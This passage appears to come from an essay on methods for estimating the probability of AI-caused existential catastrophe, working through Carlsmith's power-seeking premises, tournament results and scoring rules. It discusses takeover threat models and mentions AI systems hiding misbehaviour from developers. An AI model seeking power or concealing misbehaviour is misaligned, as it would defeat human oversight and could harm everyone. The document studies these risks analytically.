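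| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
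| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The chain makes it easy to find where the two columns disagree. The superforecasters gave the first three premises a 42% chance of all being true, against Carlsmith's 21%. Most of the gap between the final estimates comes from premise 5, where his figure is eight times theirs. Settling the dispute therefore depends mainly on whether people could recover after AI had done a trillion dollars of damage, and arguing about when advanced AI will arrive would make little difference.

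Premise 6 is partly a question of values, because some people think a future run by AI systems could be good. Anyone who counts a permanent loss of human control as an existential catastrophe by definition can drop the premise. The totals are then 5.4% and 0.5%, so the higher estimate is about 10 times the lower one instead of about 25 times.

Small changes in the inputs change the product a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five figures raises his total to 12%, and subtracting ten points lowers it to 1.8%. Few people could explain why a premise deserves 65% rather than 75%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%.

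His figure for premise 1 is also from 2021, and he invites readers to replace it with their own. A reader who keeps his other figures but now thinks such systems are 95% likely by 2070 gets an overall probability of 7.5%.

### Why the superforecasters' total was not the product

The superforecasters also estimated the chance that all six premises are true, and their median was 1%, five times the product of their answers.

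Part of the explanation may be that multiplying the median probabilities for each premise does not necessarily give the median of the forecasters' totals, just as the LEAP medians for slow and rapid progress could not strictly be combined. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 50% and 2%, another gives 2% and 50%, and a third gives 2% to both. The median for each premise is 2%, so the product of the medians is 0.04%, but the median total is 1%.

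People may also answer a single broad question differently from a chain of smaller ones. The superforecasters gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070, and a 40% chance that it does. Together these imply a chance of roughly 2.4%, about twelve times the product in the table. A higher answer is reasonable because the broad question covered another 130 years and did not require Carlsmith's particular sequence of events, but it is harder to tell whether the answer should be twelve times as high.

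Their answers about timing raise a similar doubt. They gave Carlsmith's powerful planning systems an 80% chance of being possible by 2070, twice the chance they gave AGI. The definitions differ, so the answers don't contradict each other, but Carlsmith wonders whether the difference justifies such a large gap.

An assessor can look for this problem by asking each forecaster for both a direct estimate and the product of the probabilities of the steps. In its survey, Good Judgment asked whether the two differed and in which direction. If they differ, the forecaster should work out why before choosing one, because the product is not necessarily better.

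### Judging later steps as if the earlier ones had not happened

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, which makes about 2% overall. Yudkowsky revisited this forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, when Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%, and Trump later won the nomination.

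Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably still saw Trump as a weak candidate when he pictured the later stages. A candidate who has already passed four difficult stages is probably stronger than Silver first thought. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should make this adjustment tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen.

The same mistake can occur when one underlying fact affects several steps. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is careless about AI, and that a catastrophe requires four failures, such as a company releasing a dangerous system and a regulator missing it. Each failure has an 80% chance in a careless world and a 20% chance in a careful one. Considered alone, each has a 50% chance, and multiplying four of these gives 6%. The correct answer is

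0.5 × 0.8⁴ + 0.5 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 21%

Each failure is evidence that the world is careless, which makes the next failure more likely, so the four probabilities should rise along the chain, from 50% to 68%, 76% and 79%. If the steps in a chain depend on the same companies or governments but their probabilities stay level, the chain deserves suspicion.

The adjustment can also go the other way. Carlsmith expects smaller incidents before a trillion-dollar disaster, and people may respond to them by imposing controls. To check a late premise, an assessor should briefly describe the world in which all the earlier premises are true. For premise 5, that is a world where AI systems seeking power have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage and people did not prevent it. The superforecasters' 5% is their probability for premise 5 in that world, so an assessor who finds it plausible today should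 ask whether it would still seem plausible there.

### Leaving out other routes

A chain gives the probability of one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for close variants, such as a laboratory building a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He also leaves out catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse AI, so his 5% is not an estimate of the total risk from AI.

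An assessor can look for a missing route by assuming that one premise is false and trying to tell a plausible story in which the catastrophe happens anyway. If this is easy, the premise isn't necessary. This method can't reveal routes that nobody has thought of. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that uncertainty about which outcomes are possible affects every estimate of p(doom).

Adding routes to catastrophe can inflate a forecast's total probability, an error described in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*. Leaving routes out can have the opposite effect. If a forecaster lists ten independent routes and gives each a modest-sounding 5%, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 40%. Routes may also overlap, as "AI takes over the economy" and "people gradually lose control" do, and counting both in full would count some futures twice.

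### How the number of steps changes the answer

People are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so adding steps tends to lower the product. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and twelve give 7%. Yudkowsky calls this effect, combined with the two errors above (failing to assume that the earlier stages have happened and leaving out alternatives), the "multiple-stage fallacy".

Several readers objected to the name "multiple-stage fallacy". A chain of conditional probabilities is valid mathematics, and one participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, replied that its top forecasters worked in stages all the time. The objection is reasonable, because Silver's forecast is one case and doesn't show that splitting a question usually makes forecasts worse. A critic who calls a forecast a multiple-stage fallacy should identify which step's probability is too low or which route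 to the outcome the forecast leaves out.

A dispute between a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, illustrates how hard this can be. The blogger reached a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI by multiplying five figures:

- 90% that people build superintelligent agents
- 30% that ordinary training fails to align them
- 30% that better methods also fail
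- 40% that people do not shut the systems down after near misses
- 80% that the AI systems are then able to defeat humanity

He knew of Yudkowsky's warning and said he had estimated each step assuming that the earlier failures had happened. Harms replied that good intentions are not enough, and objected that he had taken an "outside view" (a judgement from general experience) of each step separately. Harms noted that someone could use the same method to give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, which sounds cautious, and end up with a 63% chance of doom. Nobody has a separate reason for each year's figure.

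This example is also a good warning to alarmed forecasters, but it doesn't prove that 2.6% is too low. To show that, Harms has to defend higher figures for particular steps, and he spends much of his reply arguing that ordinary training will not produce aligned AI.

One test is to combine some of the steps and estimate again. Carlsmith reduced his six premises to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and still got about 5%. He doesn't consider this strong protection against bias, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. The number of steps can't explain that gap, since both estimates use the same premises. Soares thinks dangerous AI will be far harder to make safe than Carlsmith does, and far more certain to win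 against humans.

### When a detailed story seems more likely than its parts

Detail can also make a catastrophe seem more probable than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together cannot be more probable than one of them alone. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

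A story about AI can have the same effect, because each event makes the next seem natural. Carlsmith has some of this doubt about his own argument, which strikes him as "a very specific way things could go". Readers can check a story's probability against that of its least probable event, since the story can't be more probable than any event in it. Anyone who gives a story 20% must therefore give every event in it at least 20%.

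A reassuring story needs the same check. "Regulators will notice the problem, agree on a response and enforce it in time" is a chain of three events and may sound more likely than it is.

### Means, medians and uncertain inputs

A forecaster who is unsure of a premise may prefer a range to a single number. Suppose two premises each have a true probability of either 10% or 90%, and the forecaster thinks both values are equally likely and the premises are unrelated. The average for each premise is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the product has four equally likely values, 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, with a mean of 25% and a median of 9%. With four such premises, the mean is 6.3% and the median is 0.8%.

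The median is lower because one small factor makes the product small, and a large factor can't make up for it. Multiplying by 10% divides the product by ten, and even the largest possible factor, 100%, only leaves it unchanged.

Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, used this effect to argue that most people in the field overestimate the danger. He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, asking six questions based on Carlsmith's premises and assuming that someone would build AGI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasts, each made by multiplying one randomly chosen answer to each of the six questions. About half the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher.

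His headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds. Calculating it means converting each result to odds (the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of no catastrophe), multiplying all the odds, taking the 5,000th root and converting the answer back to a probability. This method gives very low results much more influence than an ordinary mean does. The ordinary mean of the same results was about 9.7%, six times as high.

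Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a person deciding how to act needs the ordinary mean. If there is an even chance that the risk is 1% and an even chance that it is 49%, the overall risk is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and someone who bet at those odds would lose money on average.

The objection is correct. One in twenty of Bates's simulations had a risk of at least 50%, and these alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, more than the 1.6% total. Uncertainty about the inputs doesn't lower the mean when they are independent, because the mean of the products then equals the product of the means, as in the example with two premises. The ordinary mean was below 18.7% because Bates had also used the geometric method to average the answers to each question, and for these answers it gave higher averages than the ordinary method.

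Bates borrowed his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people have found no alien civilisations. The spread of results does solve that puzzle, because the average number of civilisations is misleading about whether any exist. If a coin toss decided whether the universe has ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none. Bates's simulations, however, produce probabilities of catastrophe, and averaging those gives the overall probability that an official needs.

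Other weaknesses affect the distribution of his results as well as the headline figure. Picking each answer from a different person breaks any connection between the answers, and Bates acknowledges that the method fails when the inputs are linked, for example if AGI built by a certain technical path is also easier to align. The range of answers reflects disagreement among 42 people, which may be a poor measure of how uncertain anyone should be. Commenters pointed out that a survey built around several routes to catastrophe, instead of one chain, would probably have produced much higher totals.

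The spread is still worth reporting. A 10% risk could mean that every plausible view gives about 10%, or that most views give almost zero and a few give 60%. In the second case, research that shows which view is right could save a lot of money or prevent a disaster, and Bates is right to recommend more of it. A forecaster who gives a range should therefore state both the mean and the median and label them clearly.

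(How to combine the estimates of several experts is a separate problem, for which the geometric mean of the odds has better support.)

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Even if every number in a chain is reasonable, the argument that produced the numbers may be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated risk is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. To get the full probability, an assessor can use the same formula as for AGI by 2040, replacing "AGI arrives" with "the argument is sound".

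Suppose an argument puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. An assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, and that the risk is 5% if it is. Then

P(C) = 0.001 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0059, or 0.59%

The total is almost six times the original estimate, and about 85% of it comes from the chance of error. Making the 0.1% more precise would hardly change the total, so the assessor would do better to check whether the argument is sound.

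Serious errors occur even in careful work. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons, but it reached 15 because their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. Fallout contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. Ord and colleagues recommend checking the underlying theory, the model and the calculations separately. In a forecast of AI catastrophe, the theory of how training shapes an AI system's goals may be false, the model's list of premises may omit a route to catastrophe, or someone may have multiplied the wrong numbers.

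The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. One safety analysis for an American particle accelerator used about 30 steps to put the risk of destroying the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. If there were a mistake, the calculation would no longer support such a low figure, though this would not mean that the Earth is in danger.

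The correction can also lower an alarming forecast. If an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% but has a 20% chance of being unsound, and the risk would otherwise be 10%, the total falls to 78%. Estimates in the middle can move either way. Suppose a reader accepts Carlsmith's 5% but thinks there is a 50% chance that his framing of the problem is wrong. The total is 3% if the reader would otherwise put the risk at 1%, and 7.5% if they would otherwise put it at 10%.

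The hardest number to choose is the risk if the argument is unsound. A flaw in an argument for safety is not evidence of danger, and an assessor who picks 5% has made another forecast that needs support. Trying several values helps. In the 0.1% example, a fallback risk of 1% gives a total of 0.19%, and one of 20% gives 2.1%. If the decision is the same across this range, the assessor doesn't need to choose a single value.

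A second argument with different assumptions can reduce the problem. If two arguments each support the 0.1% figure and each have an independent 10% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1%. With the same 5% fallback risk, the total falls from 0.59% to 0.15%. Physicists used this approach to assess the risk from the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. They also argued that if such black holes were stable and dangerous, those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

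Arguments about AI risk are often less independent than they look. For example, "developers will notice misbehaviour in tests" and "developers will fix misbehaviour after release" both fail if AI systems can hide their misbehaviour. An assessor should check for shared assumptions like this before treating a second argument as further reassurance.

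## Weighing the forecaster's record

Even a careful chain of premises depends on the probabilities the forecaster chose, so it is reasonable to ask how that person's earlier forecasts turned out. This is the best check on most subjects, but it is much less useful for AI catastrophe because the forecasts anyone can score so far cover other events and much shorter periods.

### Scoring a forecast

The most common scoring rule comes from weather forecasting. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950:

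Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and somebody who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25. The main alternative uses the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened:

logarithmic score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

A perfect forecast scores zero and all others score below it. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

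Under both rules, people get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance. If she reports 30%, her expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she reports 10% or 50%, it rises to 0.25.

Both rules work well for elections and rainfall, but they barely separate forecasters of rare events:

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
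|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.010 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

If a forecast catastrophe doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance beats one who gave it 10% by about 0.01 on the Brier score. A forecaster who gives an election winner 70% instead of 60% gains seven times as much. Even if the catastrophe happens, the Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. The logarithmic score does distinguish them, but nobody could calculate it if the catastrophe left no survivors.

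Likelihood ratios show how much evidence an assessor would need. Each non-event multiplies the odds in favour of the 1% forecaster over the 10% forecaster by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. To favour the 1% forecaster by 20 to 1 therefore takes

ln 20 / ln(0.99/0.90) ≈ 31.4

which means 32 independent non-events. To favour 0.1% over 1% by the same margin takes about 330. A forecast of extinction this century supplies one, and not until 2100. Splitting the century into yearly forecasts doesn't help, because each forecaster's yearly chances of survival multiply back to the same total.

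Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions unlike those about AI catastrophe. The Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament organised by an American intelligence research agency. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the project's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. This is impressive, but the measure doesn't distinguish a forecaster who gives a 40% chance to something that never happens from one who gives it 0.1%. Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that most evidence on how to forecast comes from questions where the true probability is between 20% and 80%. There is very little research on whether anyone can tell a 1% chance from a one-in-a-million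 chance.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out what skilled forecasters and specialists would conclude about such risks if they had time, money and opponents to argue with. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialized in AI.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the final stage, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, and the organisers paid prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful.

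In a summary of the AI results, the institute and Rose Hadshar give these medians. Extinction here includes a fall in population below 5,000.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
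| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion, although participants could earn money by being persuasive.

The format may partly explain why participants hardly changed their forecasts. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant complained of waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. But the sceptics and worried experts who later spent eight weeks looking for cruxes hardly changed their forecasts either,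 despite having video calls and much smaller groups.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones. This fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will be manageable for some years and dangerous later. Early in an exponential curve, people who expect it to continue and people who expect it to flatten later make similar forecasts for the next two years.

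The medians come from participants who were not a random sample of either group. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters declined to join because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. He also thought some of the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. These absences push the medians in opposite directions by unknown amounts.

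### The first results

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
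| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions. The results are not independent, because general progress in language models contributed to all of them. If they were independent, and each column were one person's forecasts, multiplying the ratios would favour the expert by about 65 to 1. The fair figure is much closer to the ratio for a single question, which is between 2 and 4. Still, these four surprising successes separated the groups more than dozens of non-events on extinction questions could.

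The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on other questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts were again further off. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

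Individual participants easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat two formulas that require no judgement, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend formula. An assessor who reads that a forecaster has a good record should therefore ask how well extending the current trend would have scored on the same questions.

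### Accuracy now and opinions about 2100

The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore did not indicate whose long-run views to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would.

This result means that neither sceptics nor people alarmed about AI can use these data to support a claim both like to make, that the best forecasters agree with them. A commenter on the institute's announcement observed that several forecasters who had excelled in another competition gave higher risks than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was tiny and that they might have noticed the pattern partly because of confirmation bias.

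The researchers could compare forecasters' short-run accuracy only with their long-run opinions, because nobody knows yet whose forecast for 2100 is accurate. The result therefore doesn't show that skill at short-run forecasting is useless for the long run.

A real relationship could also be hard to detect in these data. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so the tournament mostly compared good forecasters with each other. Luck affects a score based on 38 questions. Suppose skill and long-run opinion have a true correlation of 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill. The observed correlation would then be about 0.15, roughly the smallest distinguishable from zero in a sample of 169 people.

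Finally, most of the questions had little to do with the dispute. Predicting the price of hydrogen correctly doesn't show that someone can predict whether people will keep control of advanced AI. The AI questions were about what systems can do, and worried and unworried participants had answered them fairly similarly. Before the results came in, Karger said it was "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of outcomes to show who was right.

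The superforecasters were slow to see AI coming, which might be a reason to discount their 0.38%, and their own answers suggest by how much. In the tournament, the 78 superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey had given AI extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.225%. When the institute asked them in that survey to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the median rose to 1%. Doubt about whether AGI will arrive can therefore explain a roughly fourfold difference. A reader who is certain that it will arrive, but otherwise trusts these forecasters, should estimate about 1%. To reach 10%, the reader has to believe that they are also wrong about what happens after AGI arrives, and no question that has resolved so far tests this.

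The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would again favour the experts, though only on the speed of progress.

### Forecasts since the tournament

Later forecasters could draw on more recent trends. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. It wrote the review with AI Digest, which organised the survey, and the AI Futures Project, which has also graded the early predictions in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. Many respondents were young AI professionals, and three-quarters of them gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

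| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional hacking challenges | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
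| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Respondents did well on most of the benchmarks, which had trends they could extend. They were much worse at predicting what would happen outside the tests. Although they expected faster progress than almost anyone, they underestimated revenue by nearly half and expected about three times as much public concern as there was.

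The survey's respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but these ratings are more closely related to catastrophic harm than any benchmark in the table, and the forecasters had no trend line for them.

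People who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. The two views imply very different policies, but another year of results did not help distinguish between them.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports how experts in LEAP, a repeated survey, rated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven famous problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one when the panel answered. The median expert gave a 60% chance. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

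In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, fourteen years before the deadline. Alexander credits an OpenAI model with solving another, the Navier–Stokes problem. The median expert's Brier score is 0.16. The most confident quarter of experts scored below 0.04 and the most doubtful quarter above 0.49. The outcome favours anyone in the confident quarter over anyone in the doubtful one by a likelihood ratio of at least 2.7 to 1.

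The timing was more surprising than the score suggests. Suppose an expert in mid-2025 gave a 60% chance by the end of 2040 and thought success equally likely in every remaining year. The chance of success by November 2026 was then

1 − 0.4^(1.4/15.5) ≈ 8%

An expert who thought progress would speed up over time would have given even less.

This case alone doesn't show that the panel is too cautious about AI in general. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve early only if the answer is yes. For the first few years, then, the resolved questions will mostly be those on which AI moved fast, and any panel will look too conservative. An assessor should look at all of a forecaster's questions, including those where nothing has happened yet, before deciding that the forecaster tends to be wrong in one direction.

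### Forecasts over decades

Hardly anyone has scored forecasts over periods as long as those in the AI debate. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some from the 1950s and 1960s. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. When forecasters in different decades keep giving the same interval, they are probably not basing it on evidence about the technology. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, a finding that critics of AI forecasting have often repeated. Katja Grace later discovered that this comparison relied on a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

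Predicted dates have since moved closer instead of staying 20 years away. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. Such a large shift in one year gives little reason to trust the precise median from either survey, though the later one may be better because respondents had seen a year of rapid progress.

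A 2023 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues had better data. It used forecasts about world politics that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage even in the short run.

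So forecasting decades ahead is sometimes possible. But the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and a state that wants nuclear weapons usually spends years building reactors and enrichment plants that others can observe. AI changes fast, and the systems that worry people do not exist yet. The construction of chip factories and data centres is probably the part of the AI problem most like nuclear proliferation, and specialists may well have a lasting advantage in forecasting it. This would help them predict when powerful AI arrives but not what it will do.

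### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for existential risk because feedback on accuracy takes too long. They recommend reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting the answers of another skilled panel. The 2022 tournament used this method for all questions with dates after 2030. The idea is that forecasters who expect the other panel to work hard and get close to the truth should try to do the same.

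The main evidence for reciprocal scoring is an experiment from June 2021. Karger and colleagues randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups and asked them to predict COVID-19 figures, the weather, share prices and oil prices. In the Brier group, $100 prizes went to the people with the best Brier scores. In the reciprocal group, they went to those who came closest to a panel of superforecasters. The third group could win only by lottery. The reciprocal group was about as accurate as the Brier group, and both were more accurate than the lottery group. On a stricter measure that also graded how well people judged their own uncertainty, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

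All the forecasts were for 30 June, less than four weeks ahead. Over that range, the superforecasters' judgement was a good proxy for the truth because they have a record on questions of this kind. They have no such record on human extinction by 2100.

The mathematical model behind the method also assumes that each forecaster receives a piece of information that may be too high or too low but is correct on average. Under that condition, forecasters best predict other people's answers by reporting their honest estimates. The method fails when everyone's information is wrong in the same direction. Suppose the true risk is 10%, but both panels have read the same reassuring books and settled on 1%. A participant who says 1% gets the top score, and one who correctly says 10% loses the prize. The method also penalises a correct forecast of 0.1% if the panels share an alarming theory that puts the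 risk at 5%.

Forecasters can also be rewarded for shared laziness. Karger and colleagues imagine three people asked to predict how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. If all three write zero without doing any research, they all win the prize. The researchers suggest recruiting people who care about their reputations, requiring them to explain their reasoning and keeping the teams anonymous. These are sensible precautions against laziness and cheating, but they don't correct an honest mistake that all the forecasters make.

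In the tournament, participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower risks. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the best-scoring fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. I would not move an estimate of AI risk much because of these figures. The 0.24% comes from only five people. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, since both groups were equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their scores may reflect how well they know their colleagues.

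### What forecasters stand to gain

If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to credit the people who predicted it or criticise those who dismissed it. Publicly denying that AI will cause extinction therefore carries almost no risk to a forecaster's reputation. People who warn of extinction look slightly more foolish each year that it doesn't happen, even if they gave survival a 90% chance.

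Bets don't solve this. A sceptic could pay a worried forecaster $100 now and receive $200 in ten years if humanity still exists. But the forecaster could instead borrow $100 from a bank at 5% interest and owe only $163 after ten years, and wouldn't have to repay the bank if humanity went extinct either. So a forecaster can refuse the bet and still sincerely fear extinction.

When people aren't rewarded for accuracy, other interests can more easily influence what they say in public. AI companies attract investors and staff by predicting very powerful systems, and they also have a reason to sound confident that they can control those systems. Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of the main companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, while most of the LEAP panel expects slower progress. The leaders' predictions are among the few forecasts by interested parties that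 readers will soon be able to score.

Campaigners need attention and donations, and a frightening number with a near date brings in more of both than a cautious range does. Sceptics have interests too. Some have built an audience by arguing that claims about AI are exaggerated, and they would lose part of it if they admitted that a new system does what they said was impossible. Others work for companies that would lose money under strict regulation. Even a neutral official may see little benefit in forecasting. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that American intelligence analysts had few reasons to take part in their agencies' forecasting systems, because a bad forecast could embarrass them and people might forget a good one.

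A forecaster's interests are a reason to check the evidence more carefully, but they don't show whether the estimate is too high or too low. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to issue his warning, which is good evidence that he believes it, but not that he is right. Hubinger still works there, and his estimate of more than 10% could bring the company stricter regulation, so it is hard to dismiss as advertising. But it also suits a company that wants the public to see it as the one taking the danger seriously. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This is difficult to arrange for AI because many of the people who know most about the newest systems work for the companies that build them.

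## Handling expert disagreement and ignorance

In 2023, sceptics and concerned participants spent eight weeks looking for the cruxes of their disagreement about AI risk. At the end, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.12%, while the concerned group's was 20%, about 170 times as high. Neither group has a track record that shows which figure to trust. An official who needs a single number has to combine the two, and the result depends heavily on the method.

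### How the method decides the answer

The most familiar method is the arithmetic mean, which gives about 10%. Many forecasting researchers prefer the geometric mean of the odds, the method behind Bates's 1.6%. The odds are 0.0012 for the sceptics and 0.25 for the concerned group, which gives:

√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173

0.0173 / 1.0173 ≈ 1.7%

It is also possible to multiply the odds without taking the root. This treats each expert as having separate evidence that moved them from a shared starting probability, π:

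combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × (1 − π)/π

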